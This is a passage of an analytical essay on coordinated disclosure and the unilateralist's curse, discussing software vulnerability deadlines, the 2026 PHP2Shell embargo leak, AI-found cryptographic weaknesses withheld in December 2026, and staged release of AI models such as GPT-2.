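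Several of the essay's examples also involve something other than the unilateralist's curse. Tubman disagreed with slaveholders about right and wrong, not about how well an action would serve a shared goal. Another example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning in 1983 to be false and did not report it as an attack. He defied procedure, but he did so by holding back, as a default-to-abstain norm recommends.

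Semmelweis and Galileo are closer to the model, but their colleagues could have returned to the old practice or theory if the two men had been wrong. Nobody could undo the spread of a mirror bacterium. The objection is therefore convincing against a general duty to conform, but weak against a narrow moratorium on an irreversible act with little expected benefit. It is also a good reason to protect people such as Ellington and Zhu who publicly argue against the moratorium.

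One commenter's compromise is to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Esvelt did roughly this when he doubted a project his field admired and raised his doubts with other people before publishing them.

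## Software flaws disclosed under a deadline

The mirror life moratorium has no date on which it ends. People who find security flaws in software often set the date of publication on the day they report the flaw. This is part of coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can repair a flaw before telling the public, usually with a deadline. It normally works like this:

1. The finder privately reports the flaw to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteer project that maintains the software.
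2. The vendor confirms the flaw and works on a repair. It may share the secret with other companies that depend on the software, under an embargo (an agreement to say nothing until a set date).
3. Meanwhile the deadline runs. Ninety days is common.
4. The vendor releases a patch, which is a corrected version of the software.
5. The finder publishes the details, often a few weeks later so that users have time to install the patch. If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder may publish anyway.

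Coordinated disclosure is a kind of staged disclosure that ends in publication unless somebody makes an exception, whereas a default-to-abstain norm leaves the research unpublished. Publication is a sensible default for software because somebody else may find a secret flaw, and users can't guard against one they don't know about. Once most users have installed the patch, publishing the details does little harm and helps programmers avoid the same mistake.

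### Choosing the date in advance

A disclosure deadline, unlike a review board, leaves the decision with the person who finds the flaw, but that person commits to a schedule before forming much of an opinion about the particular flaw. If all finders do this, the most optimistic of them no longer decides for the rest, because someone who thinks the flaw is trivial waits as long as someone who thinks it could bring down a bank.

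The choice of schedule can still suffer from selection bias, because finders don't all use the same one. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between finders and vendors, has traditionally allowed 45 days before disclosure. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws, allows 120. If all three found the same flaw on the same day, the shortest deadline would determine when it became public.

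A deadline also prevents the vendor from blocking publication. The vendor pays for the repair, but its customers suffer most of the damage from an attack, so a vendor that could forbid publication might keep the flaw secret forever. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this problem. In the model, a vendor left to itself patches later than would be best for society, and the threat of publication makes it patch sooner.

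### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), the classic study, used records from the early 2000s from CERT and SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after public disclosure. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This is the effect of actual publication, though, and a deadline is supposed to work mostly through the threat of publication.

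Project Zero's record comes closer to testing whether the threat of disclosure works. *A Walk Through Project Zero Metrics* (2022) says that the team reported 376 flaws under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021, and that vendors fixed 351 (93%). The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Only one flaw in 2021 missed both the deadline and the 14-day grace period that Project Zero grants when a patch is nearly ready. There was no comparison group without a deadline, and a report from Google probably gets more attention than one from a stranger. Still, the figures show that 90 days is long enough for most large vendors.

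In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attacks on decoy computers. Attacks fell when a vendor patched a flaw that was already public, but jumped and then gradually declined when it patched a secret one. Attackers can see from a patch which part of the program has changed, so releasing one discloses much of the flaw even if nobody publishes the details.

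But attackers can exploit a flaw while it is still secret. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before they became public. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, and their number then rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Attacks tend to be few and targeted until a flaw is published, when they can reach anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

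Many users wait a long time for a patch because the company that supplies their software must first add another vendor's fix to its own product. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial meant to shorten this wait. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, and the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. The notice gives companies that will need the fix time to prepare, but it also shows attackers where to look. The PHP case provides some evidence about how much that matters.

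### How often two people find the same flaw

An embargo is worthwhile only if outsiders are unlikely to find the flaw before the repair is ready. Two studies from 2017 gave different estimates of that risk. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software, and estimated that at least two parties independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart, examined a private collection of more than 200 attack methods for flaws that were secret when the owners acquired the methods, and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed only 5.7% of those flaws within a year.

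Both studies could be right. Many people search popular browsers for flaws and report them for rewards, while owners of a private collection prefer flaws that others will struggle to find. Both studies probably undercount discoveries, because criminals and spies don't usually report the flaws they find.

Discoveries of the same flaw cluster in time. In *Taking Stock*, the share of Android flaws that somebody else found was already about 20% after 90 days and hardly rose in the next month. A steady rediscovery rate of 20% a year would mean a risk of only about 5% over 90 days. A new tool or published idea can lead several teams to look in the same place at once, so a flaw that has gone unnoticed for ten years may be found within the next ten weeks.

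### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in computer processors that could let one program read another's private data. Meltdown affected most Intel chips made since the mid-1990s, yet three teams found it independently in 2017, and two found Spectre. Project Zero's Jann Horn told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017. Fixing the flaws required changes to chips' built-in code, operating systems and cloud services, so Project Zero let its 90-day deadline pass. The companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, more than seven months after the report.

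The embargo ended six days early. The programmers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, work in public, so anyone could watch them make the repair. Observers noticed a large, hurried change with little explanation. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's chips did not need the change, and his explanation hinted at the flaw behind it. The technology site *The Register* reported the story on 2 January, outsiders began to reproduce the flaw, and the companies disclosed it the next day.

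This could happen without any insider favouring early release, because the repair itself revealed the secret. The risk grew with the number of products involved. Keeping the group small also meant that smaller cloud companies and some operating system projects had little or no warning, and that CERT, whose job is to coordinate such repairs, learned of the flaws when the public did. Intel told the US Congress that it had not warned government officials beforehand because it had no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws.

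Even with seven months to prepare, Intel released a faulty update. On 22 January it asked customers to stop installing the update because it made some computers restart unexpectedly. Nobody publicly confirmed a real attack in the following months, but this is weak evidence that the embargo protected anyone, because the flaws were difficult to exploit.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In 2026, audits using AI models found two critical flaws in it, together called PHP2Shell, which could let an outsider take control of a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024 while fixing something else.

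Nobody then knew of a practical attack, and every possible repair had drawbacks, such as breaking older software. The PHP security team decided by consensus and could not agree which drawbacks to accept, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this a "structural failure." The simple model also predicts this result when everyone must agree, although here the group wrongly withheld a repair rather than a publication. The team has since begun moving to majority decisions.

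In August 2026, outside reports ended the delay. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July, through an OpenAI programme for finding and fixing flaws, and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who puts OpenAI's discovery slightly later. The security firm Wiz followed with its own report on 24 August. The repair then took about ten weeks. Outside pressure probably helped, but the reports also proved that the danger was real, and this case doesn't show how much each contributed.

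The plan was to give the patch early to large hosting companies and software distributors, then release it to everyone on 22 October. The plan held until 20 October.

| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' official identifiers begin to circulate online |
| 20 October | PHP moves the release forward a day |
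| 21 October, 07:41 | The distributor Chainguard publishes software containing the repair |
| 21 October, about 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |
| 26 October | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists both flaws as exploited |
| 19 November | PHP patches seven critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October repair |

The leak began with a post on the forum Hacker News. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports that the post gave the flaws' identifiers, the range of affected versions and the highest possible severity score. It contained no method of attack, but the OpenAI researcher said in TechTarget that people everywhere immediately started hunting for the flaws. Project Zero's early notices could prompt a similar hunt, but they should attract less attention because they are routine and don't indicate that a flaw is catastrophic.

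Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The company deleted it, but copies spread and sped up other people's attempts. PHP could not release the patch at once because it was still being packaged, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

Of these breaches, only Chainguard's resembles the unilateralist's curse. Chainguard had received the patch under the embargo and published it more than six hours early on its own judgment. Its customers gained some protection, but attackers could study the patch before other PHP users had it. The forum poster had not known of any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, and Calif's video was an accident.

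Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said reports of attacks justified breaking the embargo. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports are unreliable. Amazon's record of an attempted attack on 17 October makes Lorenc's fear look more reasonable, but it supports his decision only if he already knew about the attempt. PHP had publicly reserved the right to release early if it saw evidence of attacks, so Lorenc could instead have taken his evidence to the other insiders and asked them to bring the release forward for everyone.

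### Precautions and attacks

Many organizations took their websites offline rather than wait for the patch. The EU's computer emergency team advised those that could not patch immediately to consider disconnecting their public websites. TechTarget reports that the UK took more than 30 government services offline, and that Dutch, German, Belgian and French government sites also shut down as a precaution. Greig counts hundreds of sites offline on 21 October. Some would have needed to close briefly for the update anyway, but the leak made the closures longer and less orderly.

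Attempts to exploit the flaws became common, but few succeeded at first. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by 26 October, decoy systems run by a Dutch laboratory had received more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses. Another researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, all on decoys he had deliberately made easy to break into. There was no confirmed public report of a successful attack on a real organization, and the security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

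GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), which tracks attacks on the company's own sensors, counted about 209,000 attempts by 28 October and two successes, both from one address. But on the same day, Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls, targets in four countries and a breach of a network linked to the US government. By 4 November, Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) described an attack that "ravages servers." The lack of mass attacks in the first week therefore doesn't mean there was no harm.

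Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concludes that coordinated disclosure worked because the largest hosts had patches before most attackers knew how to exploit the flaws. He also credits luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Both explanations are plausible, and the attack counts are consistent with either. Irei (2026) was still asking in December, in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, whether the industry had faced an emergency or overreacted. When shutting down a site prevents an attack, the shutdown can look excessive afterwards because no attack happened.

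The patch also left many servers exposed because it covered only PHP versions that the project still supports. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable systems may never receive it. Meanwhile, the attention led people to find more flaws. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reports that somebody published another flaw two days after the October patches, and that a fix was not expected until the November updates. Users of the affected feature had to wait nearly four weeks for a patch while the flaw was public.

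### How AI changes the right deadline

Coordinated disclosure depends on somebody being able to repair the flaw. No patch can repair a weakness in the mathematics behind a cipher, and nobody can update the human immune system against a published virus on a fixed schedule. Even for software, the time needed for a repair runs until users install the patch, not just until the vendor releases it.

An embargo is also more likely to fail when it includes more insiders. If each insider independently has a 1% chance of breaking it, the embargo fails 18% of the time with 20 insiders and 87% with 200. Giving a distributor an early patch protects its customers but raises the risk of a leak for everyone. It makes sense to include a company that hosts millions of sites, but a small one may add more risk than protection.

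AI has the greatest effect on rediscovery. PHP2Shell had been in the code for more than a decade before three parties reported the same underlying problem within 13 days. Calif was working in OpenAI's programme, so the three discoveries were not fully independent. But attackers can use similar models, and the attempt Amazon recorded on 17 October may mean that one of them had already found the flaw, unless somebody had stolen the details.

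Suppose an attacker has a 0.5% chance of finding a flaw in any week. The chance of finding it during a 90-day embargo is about 6%. If AI raises the weekly chance to 5%, the chance over 90 days rises to 48%, and cutting the embargo to 30 days reduces it to 20%.

That reduction happens only if the patch is ready by day 30. Otherwise, publishing tells attackers about a flaw that nobody can repair yet. If Calif had published its details after 30 days, they would have come out on 10 September, about six weeks before PHP had a patch. A shorter deadline would have put more pressure on the team, but they were already treating the repair as their top priority and eventually worked through weekends.

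Volunteer projects are mainly short of people who can make repairs. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. Since July, the team had published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team check and group reports, but a person still works on every patch. If AI makes flaws much easier to find without making repairs faster, shorter deadlines will lead to more flaws being published before they are patched, and perhaps to more incomplete repairs. Giving defenders early access to the strongest models, as some AI developers have done, helps only if they can act on what they find.

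A better policy would probably keep about 90 days as the outer limit and shorten it when evidence shows that others are learning of the flaw. Project Zero already allows only seven days when attackers are using a flaw, and PHP's early-release rule worked on the same principle. A second independent report should also count, since it shows that the flaw has become easier to find. In the PHP case, the insiders would then have reconsidered the date on 11 August, the day the first report arrived. They might still have needed ten weeks, but they could have prepared an emergency release and warned the largest sites well before the forum post forced them to hurry.

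## The cryptographic weaknesses withheld in December 2026

On 5 December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found mathematical weaknesses in ciphers that protect the internet. They decided not to publish the details and, unlike most people who find software flaws, set no date for doing so. No patch can fix a weakness of this kind, so everyone who relies on the cipher has to replace it, which can take years.

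### What the companies and the government disclosed

Researchers at the two companies found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, according to the joint statement Anthropic (2026) published. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when." They did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public.

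The government had issued its own warnings three days earlier. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government systems, urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Post-quantum cryptography consists of encryption and digital-signature methods that should withstand quantum computers, which could one day break many current methods. It relies on different mathematical problems from the older methods, and the companies say their discoveries don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency.

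The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a separate statement that day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office found no "immediate and widespread threat." Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

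Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, suggests that an attack may be barely practical now, with few organizations able to afford it, and still become cheaper later. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Such an attack doesn't endanger today's online shopping, but it could expose a diplomatic message that an adversary recorded years ago and still wants to read.

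VandeHei also reports that the private talks had been going on since the summer and involved Google to a lesser extent. The NSA then published its warning sooner than the companies expected.

### Why other discoveries came out

Anthropic had already published two other sets of AI-found results about cryptography in 2026. The first came out on 28 July and reached a wider public in August through articles such as Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption*. An unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a better attack on a simplified version of AES, one of the world's most widely used ciphers. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the simplified version has fewer rounds than the one people use.

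The model also found a weakness in HAWK, a digital-signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026). For the smallest test version, the attack cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, about a month before it told the public, and the designers later withdrew the scheme.

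On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The security of two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depends on certain lattice problems being very hard to solve. Both standards use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes them more efficient but may also give attackers something to exploit.

The main paper describes a way for a quantum computer to exploit the extra pattern in structured lattices. The number of operations this attack needs grows much more slowly with key size than in earlier attacks, but it starts so high that the attack would be faster only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that it would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against the weakest versions of the standards.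 That is vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack the extra pattern.

| Result | Was the target in wide use? | Was the attack practical? | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified AES, July | Only the full version | Not against the full version | A paper |
| HAWK, July | No | Only against the smallest test version | A paper, after a warning to the designers |
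| Structured lattices, November | Yes | No | Papers and computer-checked proofs |
| Unnamed weaknesses, December | Yes | Perhaps, with enough computing power | Only the fact that they exist |

Neither company has published a rule for these decisions, but the decisions have been consistent. Anthropic released attacks that nobody could carry out or that targeted systems nobody depended on, while the two companies withheld attacks that might be feasible against widely used systems.

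This distinction relies on a forecast, because an impractical attack can become practical. Anthropic tried and failed to turn the lattice attack into a practical threat, but one team's failure is limited evidence that others will fail. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, predicts improvements in the near future but leaves open whether they will endanger the standards.

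Publishing the lattice papers still seems right, because governments want everyone to adopt these standards and people will rely on them for decades. The outside group used the results to argue that NIST should standardize alternatives based on different mathematics. That advice is much more useful now than it would be after the whole internet had switched to structured lattices.

The lattice papers also had better outside review. On 16 November, Anthropic sent drafts to several cryptographers who belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which lists 21 members on its website. Some members have a stake in the standards, including Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who helped design both. But the papers are public, so anyone can check the group's estimate.

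The result that mattered least in practice had the most independent scrutiny. The companies have described no comparable outside review of the December weaknesses. The best public confirmation comes from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, adds that the NSA briefed the centre.

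Every extra reviewer could leak the result. Rumours about the lattice papers started around the time the drafts went out and spread for two weeks before publication. They included false claims that AI had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method.

Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had received a briefing, also accidentally gave away the main paper's title. On 29 November he posted a hash of it, a short digital fingerprint that would let him prove later that he had known the title without revealing it now. But he had not added any random characters before hashing, so anyone who guessed the title could confirm the guess. Somebody had worked it out by the next morning, according to the timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The mistake did little harm because Anthropic published the papers that evening. A similar slip about the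 December weaknesses might have revealed to attackers which method to try.

### Two discoveries and one adviser

Either company could have published its discovery alone, so the unilateralist's curse was a risk. In the simple model, if two companies decide independently about a result worth −1, there is a 29% chance that at least one wrongly releases it, and with three companies the chance is 40%. If they all follow one adviser who is no more accurate than they are, the chance falls to 16%. Consulting the government could therefore reduce selection bias even if the officials had no special insight.

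The companies' agreement is weak evidence that withholding was correct, because the same officials advised both. If those officials overestimated the danger of publishing, or underestimated how soon others would find the weaknesses, both companies probably made the same mistake. It would have been better if each company had written down its own view before talking to the government. With three independent companies, following the majority view would reduce the model's error rate to 7%.

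The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since part of its job is to read other people's encrypted messages. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) speculates that the agency already knew of a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used method, and gave up the secret only because AI models could now find it too. There is no direct evidence for this, and the NSA urged people to stop using the methods it would have been exploiting. But the conflict exists whether or not Wang is right, and it is a good reason to add advisers with no intelligence role. The Cryptography Incident Review Group already advises on how to disclose a break.

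Secrecy may not last long, because two companies made discoveries of this kind within a few months of each other. They have not revealed whether they found the same weakness. If they did, another team with a similar model could probably find it too. If they found different ones, outsiders may take longer to rediscover either, but there are probably more weaknesses to find.

Suppose four other groups each have a 20% chance per year of finding one of the withheld attacks. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 41% by the middle of 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing the affected cryptography in their own systems. It rises to about 97% by the start of 2031, the American and British authorities' goal for the wider transition, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The 20% is only a guess, but secrecy protects organizations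 that move quickly much more than those that keep to the 2031 timetable.

The missing discovery dates make the procedure harder to judge. The warning was fast if the companies made their main discoveries in November, but if they made them in June, other defenders lost about six months to prepare. Publishing the dates might help rivals estimate how quickly the models are improving, but the companies could at least let an independent reviewer check how long the government took to act.

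### A warning without a name

The December warnings let some defenders start work. Google and Mozilla announced plans to move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve with 256-bit keys. On 15 March 2027, Google Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys from certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites, according to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026).

Part of the web was already prepared. Martin reports that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic. ML-KEM keeps a connection's contents secret, but websites also need digital signatures to prove they are genuine. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, considers signatures harder to replace, because a system stays vulnerable as long as it accepts even one old key.

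Everyone else had to guess which methods were weak. Valsorda started from the NSA's list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. The list includes elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, but not RSA. He reasoned that an attack that needed a quantum computer would not be urgent without a big advance in quantum hardware, which nobody had mentioned, so the new attack must work on ordinary computers. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

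Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure of this. The agency had already recommended P-384 and RSA with long keys, so the new list might have looked the same without any new attack. The security expert Bruce Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though he warned that cryptographers call a method broken long before anyone can use the attack in practice.

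Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had received a briefing and gave broader advice. He told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk, according to Ma (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. But the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), took the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress against it. A hospital's IT department reading both would not know whether to replace RSA now or later. Replacing everything is cautious, but staff might spend months on RSA that they could have spent on a system that was actually in danger.

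Investors also had to guess whether the weaknesses affected bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures to show that an owner has authorized a payment. The Rupture Brief gives bitcoin's price as about $59,600 at the close on 1 December, the day before the NSA's warning, and $43,200 on the afternoon of 5 December, a fall of more than 25%. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose. The joint statement of 5 December was partly an attempt to calm people, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports a US official saying that nobody needed to hoard food. The statement didn't reveal whether it concerned the mathematics behind bitcoin, and bitcoin's price rose for only a few hours.

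The case for naming the algorithm depends partly on whether Valsorda is right. If he is, attackers who can read an NSA advisory already know where to look, and the silence mainly confuses operators with less expertise. Otherwise, withholding the name still keeps useful information from attackers, but many organizations are hurrying to replace the wrong thing. Only people with access to the findings can tell which is true. The case for naming the algorithm gets stronger as more experts reach the same correct conclusion, so the companies and the government should regularly reconsider their silence.

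Withholding results can also give information away, because a company that publishes in nearly every other branch of mathematics can't easily hide that it is holding back results in one. In October, Birch pointed out that cryptography was conspicuously absent from a large collection of mathematics papers that OpenAI had released. On 25 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the companies were holding back cryptographic discoveries.

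### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She defends a company's choice to keep an attack secret when defenders need time to respond, but she opposes avoiding the search for attacks. She argues that people can trust a cipher only because it has survived serious attempts to break it. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain mathematical discoveries, so slowing legitimate research would leave adversaries free to find the same attacks first.

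Goldwasser's article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the HAWK case supports her argument. If nobody had used AI to attack HAWK, NIST might have made it a standard and discovered the weakness only after millions of people had started using it. The December warning also depended on this kind of research, which produced the discoveries that the NSA passed on.

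Her argument is less convincing for systems already in wide use. Designers can withdraw a candidate like HAWK in weeks, but replacing a deployed method takes years. During those years somebody could steal the attack, a risk the laboratory creates by finding it. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials feared China would do this.

The government apparently preferred the second policy. According to VandeHei, the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had already told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography, including factoring and lattice problems. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. The next day, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research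 Into Cryptography Is Paused*, cited Reuters as confirming that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had.

The joint statement is awkward because Anthropic and OpenAI quoted Goldwasser's argument against slowing research in the same week that reports described them as having slowed theirs. They may have meant that they would resume once their security improved, but they have published no condition for ending the pause. The pause works as a default-to-abstain norm among three companies and doesn't bind anyone else with a capable model.

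The Rupture Brief criticizes the secrecy on different grounds, arguing that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. VandeHei mostly approves of the cooperation but compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime." These complaints don't show that withholding the attacks was a mistake, but they do show that the public has no way to find out whether it was, because the people who made the decision also control the evidence.

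### Voluntary review and proof without disclosure

The NSA has tried before to influence what cryptographers publish. In the 1980s it sought a standing committee to review academic manuscripts, according to int08h. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary system. Researchers would send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask them to change or withhold material, but they could refuse. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented.

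A voluntary system like this has the same gap as self-referral in pathogen research, because the most confident authors can skip it. It can still be useful when some people do. Suppose five researchers could each publish a result worth −1, and the NSA is as accurate as any one of them. With no review, the chance of wrongful release is 58%. If all five follow the NSA's advice, it falls to 16%. If one relies on his own estimate instead, it is 29%, half the risk with no review.

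Cooperation was probably easier to arrange in 2026, since only a few companies had models strong enough to find these weaknesses. But the 1981 system dealt with finished papers, while the 2026 request reportedly extended to the research itself. An academic who disagreed with the NSA in 1981 could also publish and let other cryptographers judge who was right, whereas outsiders in December 2026 had nothing to examine.

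A technique that Goldwasser helped to invent could give them something. A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a cryptographic attack, it could work like this:

1. The company writes its attack as a program and commits to it, so that it can't change the program later.
2. A public procedure that the company doesn't control generates random test problems.
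3. The company runs the program and produces a mathematical certificate that it solved the problems within a stated number of steps.
4. Anyone can check the certificate, but nobody can recover the program from it.

Google's quantum computing researchers did something similar in spring 2026. They had found a way for a quantum computer to break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer resources than previously estimated. They published the new estimate with a zero-knowledge proof that they had suitable circuits, but kept the circuits secret. Nobody yet has a quantum computer large enough to run them.

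For the December weaknesses, an even simpler demonstration might be possible. Outsiders could generate a key for a small version of the affected cipher, which would take little computation to attack, and ask the company to recover it. A zero-knowledge proof could then show how many steps the attack takes, so that others could estimate how much computation it would take to break the full version.

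Either method would require the companies to name the cipher, and would help attackers by confirming that an attack was worth looking for. Neither would settle whether publishing the attack was wise. But operators could stop arguing about whether RSA or P-256 was the problem, and they wouldn't have to rely on the NSA's word that the attack existed. They would still have to trust the reassurance that there is no immediate threat, because a proof can show that an attack needs no more than a certain amount of computation, but not that nobody has found one that needs less.

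## Staged release of AI models from GPT-2 to 2026

The attacks that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026 were results that their AI models had produced. A model can itself be a hazardous result, because anyone who can use it freely can produce more such attacks. Developers who worry about a new model have often released it in steps, and there are three ways to do this:

- Staging by size means releasing a smaller, weaker version of the model first.
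- Staging by recipient means giving the model to selected people or organizations first.
- Staging by time means waiting between steps so that others can prepare.

Most real releases combine them.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 was an OpenAI language model that could write coherent paragraphs, which was unusual in 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. In February 2019 the company released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 1.5 billion in the full version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI learned over the next nine months.

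OpenAI first watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse but nobody doing it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The people discussing it showed little technical skill, and OpenAI thought press coverage of the first release had attracted them. In May it released the 355-million-parameter version, along with sample text from all four versions to help researchers build detectors. In one test, where guessing would have scored 50%, OpenAI's own simple detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest version but only 74% on text from the largest.

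Four universities and institutes also studied GPT-2 for OpenAI. Cornell researchers picked the most readable fake news stories from each version and showed them to people. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions the rate was about 75%, statistically similar to the rate for real *New York Times* articles.

OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August. A follow-up study at Cornell found that going from this version to the full one made less difference to credibility than the previous increase in size. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing. Its output soon reflected that ideology, and an existing detector missed most of it. OpenAI's latest detector recognized about 95% of text from the full version. The company still saw no serious move towards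 misuse, and it released the full version in November.

OpenAI said that real cases of misuse would affect when it released larger versions of GPT-2, but it named no result that would make it stop. It went ahead despite learning that text from larger versions was more convincing and harder to detect, and that extremists could easily adapt the model. Evidence of serious misuse might have led it to stop, but the company looked mostly in public forums and admitted that state-backed groups were difficult to observe.

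Stopping would also have achieved less as the months passed, because outsiders were copying the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, made his own version and planned to publish it but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI's last release stage, partly to show that it could be done. This was a small example of the unilateralist's curse, since Leahy's restraint achieved little once the Brown group had published. By November, OpenAI thought secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could replicate its results.

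In hindsight, delaying the full release of GPT-2 looks like a mild case of wrongful withholding, because far stronger models later became available to everyone. The mistake probably did little harm, since programmers were already building writing and coding tools with the smaller versions.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The fear was better founded in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

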